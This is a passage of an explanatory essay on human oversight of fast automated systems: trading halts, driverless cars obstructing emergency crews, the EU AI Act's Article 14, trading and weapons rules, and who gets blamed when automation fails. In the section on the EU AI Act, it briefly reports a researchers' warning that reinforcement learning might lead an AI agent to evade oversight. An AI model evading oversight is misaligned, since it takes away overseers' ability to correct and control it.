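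In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt for when a leading share index moved 5%, and a halt for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index fell 5%, triggering the first halt, and reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it went from 5% down to 7% down within a minute or two of reopening, and the trading day ended in less than half an hour. China's regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who had failed to sell before the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly before the second.

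Research on other markets is mixed. In 2003 Cho and colleagues found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but they had only weak evidence of this at the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain in 2007. One plausible reason for the difference is that Spanish shares went into a short auction when they reached their limit, so traders lost little by waiting, whereas Taiwan's limit lasted all day.

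Trading in American shares halted for 15 minutes four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. On three of those days the market closed lower than where it had halted, but the fall never reached the 13% level. This counts against a magnet effect as strong as China's, but it doesn't show how far the market would have fallen without the halts.

After the American tariff announcements, the S&P 500 fell by nearly 5% on 3 April 2025 and by 6% the next day, without reaching the first threshold for halting trading. On 7 April South Korea's exchange used a narrower rule that suspended only orders from trading programs, for five minutes. People could still trade by hand, so the rule was an unusually direct way of slowing a market to human speed.

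Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared circuit breaker. When prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, their software automatically closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money within a day, and many of those forced sales pushed prices down further. Binance, the largest exchange, later compensated customers for losses caused by faulty prices on its own platform, paying them about $283 million rather than cancelling trades.

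The following month, on 28 November, a cooling fault at a data centre halted CME's markets for more than ten hours, as Investor's Business Daily's *CME Outage* reported. An unplanned stop like this is dangerous because traders don't know when they will next be able to sell or hedge what they hold. In a planned halt, they know when it will end and can change their orders during it.

### When stopping a car does harm

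On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over was its planned fallback state for such a crash, and would have been sensible after a minor bump in a busy lane. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look before moving. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after similar crashes. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

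Stopping in place is not always safe either. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes driverless cars that could not handle the scenes of fires and crashes and stood still for minutes at a time. In August 2023, after a bus with a human driver hit a man in San Francisco, three Cruise cars got caught in the resulting traffic jam, and an ambulance pulled up behind one of them.

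By 2026 the problem was common enough for the federal regulator, NHTSA, to write to the whole industry. Its letter of 8 July described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus their resources on a fix immediately. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the letter named no companies or incidents, though local media had reported a Waymo car partly blocking fire engines on their way to a burning block of flats in Dallas in May.

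Accounts of the mass shooting in Austin show how hard it is to measure the harm. An ambulance service spokesperson said the car a police officer moved had interfered only briefly, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). But The Austin Chronicle reported that firefighters then found four or five more Waymo cars lined up at a junction on a route they had cleared for ambulances. Firefighters and police spent several minutes trying to wave them on while ambulances backed up behind the cars. The cars moved only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote staff.

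Collision statistics leave out nearly all of this. A car that stops whenever it is unsure can have an excellent crash record and still delay an ambulance. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including blocked traffic and ignored police directions. In 2024 the city recorded only two collisions involving them, while the county had 15,872 vehicle crashes.

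Waymo replied to NHTSA that its cars meet active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone and respond appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to Live in the Future. Waymo and NHTSA can both be right, because one failure in every 10,000 encounters would still mean five a week in that state.

### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger acts sooner, and a person is better placed to tell a real emergency from a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *r* the harm per second while the system keeps running, *t* the time a person would take to stop it, and *s* the harm done by a needless stop. If the person always judges correctly, the machine should stop itself without waiting when

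p·r·t > (1 − p)·s

At Knight, *r* was about $170,000 a second. If a person needed a minute to decide, waiting would cost about $10 million in a real emergency. Even if a needless stop cost $1 million, an automatic stop would be worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than about a 9% chance of being real. The case is stronger for a factory robot, since a needless stop loses only a few seconds of production and a late one may leave a worker with a crushed hand.

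Stopping automatically can itself be dangerous. A car that halts at every flashing light will sometimes block an emergency vehicle. It is safer for the car to slow down automatically and ask a person where to wait, provided the answer comes quickly. During the San Francisco blackout, it often didn't, so police and firefighters also need a way to move the car themselves.

Another reason to make market-wide halts automatic is that if officials decided case by case, traders would try to guess the decision and act before it. With a published threshold, everyone knows in advance when trading will stop and for how long, even if the threshold creates some magnet effect.

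People usually have more time to decide whether to restart a system than whether to stop it. Somebody should check that a robot's cell is empty or that a trading program's fault is gone, because an automatic restart could repeat the harm. People also need to decide whether to cancel trades and how to close unwanted positions, since these decisions determine who bears the loss.

People also need a manual stop for faults that no automatic threshold covers. At Citigroup in 2022, automatic controls suspended most of the mistaken sales, but the trader had to cancel the rest. A manual stop works best if its users don't have to explain the fault first. A firm could require staff to disconnect any program that exceeds its position limit if nobody can explain why within a minute. It should then not penalise them for false alarms.

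## Laws that require human oversight, and who is held responsible

Several laws now require a person to watch an automated system and be able to step in. They generally describe what that person must be able to do, but rarely say how quickly the system must let them do it. If the person fails to prevent an accident, courts and regulators have to decide whether to blame that person, the employer or the designer.

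### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the best-known requirement of this kind. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice malfunctions;
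- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have to assess an output and override it. This hardly matters for a loan application, which can wait. But if an output takes effect within a second and the overseer needs ten seconds to assess it, the power to override is useless unless the maker slows the system down or makes its actions reversible.

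The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly confirms 5% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.25%. But they will probably look at the same blurred photograph, so the real figure is likely to be higher.

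Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for dividing duties between the company that builds a system and the company that uses it, so that "nobody is really responsible for the human-machine system as a whole". Under the draft, the company using the system had to follow the maker's instructions, but had no duty to train the overseer, give them authority or arrange their shifts to prevent fatigue. Article 26 of the final Act fixes part of this by requiring that company to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention fatigue or workload. The draft also expected overseers to "fully understand" the system, which the final text softened to "properly understand".

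Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain that software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness is high-risk, while a customer-service program built in much the same way usually isn't. Trading algorithms are not listed as high-risk, as ESMA acknowledges in its briefing. Article 14 therefore applies to the AI a bank uses to assess borrowers but not to the AI it uses to trade shares.

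The Act also excludes military systems, and it leaves cars to vehicle-safety law, though the EU must take Article 14 into account when it next writes rules for them. So the EU's main law on human oversight of AI has little direct effect on trading programs, driverless cars or weapons, the systems where people have the least time to intervene.

Even where Article 14 applies, its duties have not started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

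One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. Until then, companies must decide for themselves what effective oversight means. This is hardest for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions using other software. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning might lead an agent to evade oversight.

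### Staff who monitor trading algorithms

The EU's older rules for algorithmic trading are much more specific about staff. RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, requires a trading firm to employ enough staff with the skills to manage its algorithms. They must have those skills when hired or gain them through later training, for which RTS 6 sets no deadline. Risk and compliance staff must know enough to follow up automatic alerts and have the authority to challenge traders.

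The independent risk team that monitors trading in real time must not report to the trader whose algorithm it watches, though it may belong to another company. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff whenever the firm is trading, and the firm must test its contact arrangements, including those for out of hours. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for complying with the rules.

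Monitors' independence from traders is useful because a trader loses money by halting a profitable program, and a subordinate may not want to insist on it. But both of Citigroup's monitoring teams were separate from the trader who made the May 2022 error, and neither stopped the sale.

If the stress tests in RTS 6 covered people in more detail, they might have exposed the weaknesses of both teams. Every year, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. It must also check that its monitoring procedures can withstand market stress. One of Citigroup's teams received 284 alerts in six seconds, but RTS 6 doesn't specify how many alerts a team should be able to handle.

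With an alert due within five seconds, staff can realistically stop a program that loses money steadily, but not a crash that lasts milliseconds.

### Human judgment in weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, although many people think it requires a person to approve every attack. Most weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

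The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgment over each target, or only over where to switch the weapon on and for how long. Because of this flexibility, commanders can meet the requirement however fast the weapon operates, but it is also hard to say when someone has broken it.

The design requirements are more concrete. A weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show what state the weapon is in, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The second Patriot shooting of 2003 shows why this is necessary, since the crew didn't realise that readying the launchers would allow them to fire. A weapon must also break off an attack or seek further instructions if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended.

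The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks while a person supervises. They are exempt because a crew facing a dozen missiles doesn't have time to approve each shot. But a supervisor is also least able to catch mistakes during such attacks, so the exemption removes an extra design check from the weapons whose operators can help least. The other requirements, including realistic testing and training, still apply.

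The directive is a department policy, not an act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it. A senior official can also waive the review in urgent cases.

### Rules for remote operators

The United States has no federal standards for the people who advise driverless cars remotely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that the senator would soon introduce a bill covering where these people work, their qualifications, the latency of their connections and what companies must report. He also urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. He appears not to have introduced the bill by early December.

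The dispute over qualifications is mostly about driving licences. Senator Markey's office found that about half of Waymo's remote agents work abroad and need only a local licence. At the other companies, nearly all agents hold American licences, except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a physical disability. Getting a licence requires knowing the rules of the road, which is relevant to advising a car, but also steering and parking, which are not. Requiring an American licence would probably not have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, because that agent was in Michigan. Requiring companies to report how often agents give wrong answers would reveal more about the agents' competence.

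States have moved faster, mainly because driverless cars were getting in the way of ambulances and fire engines. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new rules that require licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets. Texas law already treats the owner of the driving system as the car's operator in traffic enforcement, so the company gets the ticket even if a remote agent gave bad advice.

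California's AB 1777, a law in effect since July 2026, lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires a voice link between the car and a remote human operator, and gives companies two minutes to direct their cars away from an area that emergency services want cleared. That is enough time to send one instruction to a whole fleet, but far too short if many of the cars are stuck and each needs a person's help, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

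In the District of Columbia, a revised bill of November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set a ratio of operators to vehicles and require a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). It would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

A minimum ratio of operators to cars limits how long cars wait when many request help at once. Suppose 200 cars request help together and each answer takes 20 seconds. With one operator for every ten cars, the last car gets its answer after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. With one for every 43, roughly Waymo's ratio in early 2026, it waits more than 14 minutes. The bill doesn't yet contain a number, and a strict ratio would leave most operators idle on ordinary days.

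Since 2021, German law has required each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, a task people do poorly.

### Do the mandates ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to the machine, override it in biased ways or fail to notice its mistakes. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, since a government can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say.

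Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

His evidence comes mainly from slow decisions, such as judges reading risk scores. The objection is stronger for fast systems, where people also run out of time. But fast systems are often easier to test. A firm can plant a faulty order and time the response, while it is hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule a risk score.

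Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake that leads lawmakers to write such rules. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, recalls that people are flexible, and adds a person. This overlooks how the person and the machine affect each other. The person may slow the machine down without correcting it, and the machine's speed leaves the person too little time to use that flexibility.

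They recommend that lawmakers first decide what the person is for. The person may be there to correct errors, keep things going when the machine breaks down, treat people with dignity, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process down. These purposes can require different designs. For example, someone assigned to slow down police use of face recognition can succeed just by being slow, but would fail at correcting a trading program if they worked at the same speed.

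The European data protection regulator, the EDPS, adds that formal authority may not be enough. An operator may let a doubtful output stand for fear of the consequences of overriding a machine that turns out to be right.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can get the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

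One of her examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The operators seemed at first to have caused the accident, because their actions uncovered the reactor core, but they were acting on false information. According to Crootof and colleagues, an instrument showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core.

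An even better example of the idea is the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer had a new navigation system that kept producing errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this switched off safeguards and let one steering station take control from another without warning. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. They thought they had lost the steering, and the ship turned into the other vessel's path.

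The navy charged the captain with homicide, and he eventually pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences. The navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its other destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

The Tempe crash is less clear. The driver could have stopped the car if she had been watching, so she had much more control than the *McCain*'s helmsmen did. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible, but it's harder to see why she faced a criminal charge and Uber did not.

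The person operating an automated system is not always the one held responsible when it fails. After the failures at Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, regulators fined the companies, because financial rules make the firm responsible for controlling its trading. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes, but investigators found faults in the plane's design and training materials, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge.

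The prospect of blame also changes how people use their power to intervene. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Its maker insists that the doctor decides, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and so has a strong reason to follow the score even when it's wrong. Traders similarly have a reason to leave an algorithm running if their firm punishes needless stops more reliably than late ones.

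### When oversight can work

Sarah Sterz and colleagues answered the critics in 2024 by setting out four conditions under which human oversight can be effective. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, define them roughly as follows:

- *Causal power*: the person can change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of intervening.
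- *Self-control*: the person can govern their own actions, without exhaustion, intoxication or threats getting in the way.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly. Bad working conditions can erode this as well as malice.

The four conditions are hard to meet because the person needs all of them at once. If each holds in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four hold in only about 66%. In real-time systems, they also have to hold while there is still time to act. Epistemic access, for example, requires a driver to understand the danger early enough to prevent the crash.

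The table applies them to a trader with a kill switch and to a remote assistant like Waymo's, who gives advice but can't drive.

| Condition | Trader with a kill switch | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Strong over waiting orders, none over completed trades | Can answer or suggest a path, but can't brake |
| Epistemic access | Sees positions and alerts, but may not know which program is at fault | Sees live and recent video, but joins in the middle of the scene |
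| Self-control | Weakened by stress and by habitual clicking | Weakened by long shifts and sudden queues |
| Fitting intentions | May hesitate to stop a program that could be profitable | May hurry, if the employer measures handling time |

The trader mainly lacks knowledge. Anybody at Knight with the right access could have disconnected the router, but for 45 minutes the staff didn't understand what it was doing. Better screens would help, and so would a rule that lets people stop a program without understanding it. The trader also loses causal power while investigating, because trades keep completing.

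The remote assistant falls short mainly on causal power, because the assistant can influence the car only when it asks for help. A wrong answer can send a car past a school bus, but the assistant can do nothing about a car that enters a closed lane without asking. The assistant is therefore not a general safeguard against the car's mistakes. The assistant can be responsible for the quality of an answer if the video was clear and there was time to look at it, but the company is responsible when the car doesn't ask.

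The four conditions are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving compliance. They don't specify how much knowledge is enough, and a company could claim to meet them all without doing so in practice.

### Designing oversight for air-traffic control

Gaube and colleagues turned ideas like these into a template that an organisation can fill in before it relies on human oversight. For monitoring, the organisation has to establish whether the overseer will receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervening, it has to establish whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances.

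One of their examples is air-traffic control, which looks like a hard case because nobody can park an aircraft in mid-air while they think. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecast each aircraft's path, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to resolve them. The oversight works at several speeds:

1. Controllers compare the AI's predictions with radar and other information, then accept, change or override its recommendations. They can also ask a pilot or supervisor to verify something, or switch off a function that is misbehaving.
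2. Supervisors watch the workload across sectors of airspace, and merge quiet sectors or split busy ones.
3. Engineers and experienced controllers replay incidents from the logs, find out why a prediction was wrong and have developers correct the system.
4. Compliance staff check the records against aviation rules and can demand changes or suspend a system.

If the AI tools or the main systems fail, many control centres have a basic backup that does just enough to land everyone safely.

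Much of human oversight in air traffic control depends on giving controllers time. If a conflict is predicted 20 minutes ahead, the controller has time to think and to ask someone else. Splitting a busy sector gives each controller fewer aircraft to think about. The rules for driverless cars include few such measures. The nearest equivalent to splitting a sector is a ratio of operators to cars, which only some places have considered.

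The example is an exercise on paper, so it doesn't prove that the template makes oversight safer. Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air-traffic control, but the Überlingen collision of 2002 came close to being a case of it, because the controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact. A good oversight design therefore also has to specify when an automatic system takes precedence over the person.

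The template did expose a problem in another example, about hiring. Writing down who did what showed that two people were officially responsible for oversight, and that each might leave it to the other. The same exercise might have helped Citigroup's two monitoring teams.

### Placing the duty on firms and designers

The main argument for making the firm responsible is that it can prevent many more accidents than an operator can. An operator can usually do little more than pay attention, whereas the firm chooses the warning time, the number of staff, the length of shifts and the limits on what the machine may do.

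Suppose a second crew member in each test car costs $100,000 a year and reduces the expected cost of crashes by $300,000. A company that bears the whole cost of crashes will hire the second person. If the company can avoid three-quarters of that cost by blaming the driver, hiring saves it only $75,000, which is less than the $100,000 cost, so it won't hire the second person.

Several laws follow this reasoning. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence,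 but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a faulty trading program.

Financial regulation also covers the people who design trading algorithms. Since 2017, FINRA has required those mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm at an American broker to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. This suggests that designers, as well as the traders at the screen, need to understand the market.

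There are good objections to moving all the responsibility to firms. An operator who expects no consequences may take less care, and somebody who watches television while supervising a car has done something wrong, whatever the employer's failings. A firm may also treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Crootof and colleagues point out that liability rules can discourage firms from keeping people involved at all, even where people help.

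It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The operator would be responsible for what a competent person could have done with the time and information available, and the firm for everything that determined that time and information. Applying this after an accident requires records of when the alert appeared, what was on the screen and how many other alerts the operator faced. Aviation and trading firms already keep many such records. For driverless cars, requiring companies to keep them and give them to investigators would probably help more to establish who was responsible than another rule requiring a human in the loop.
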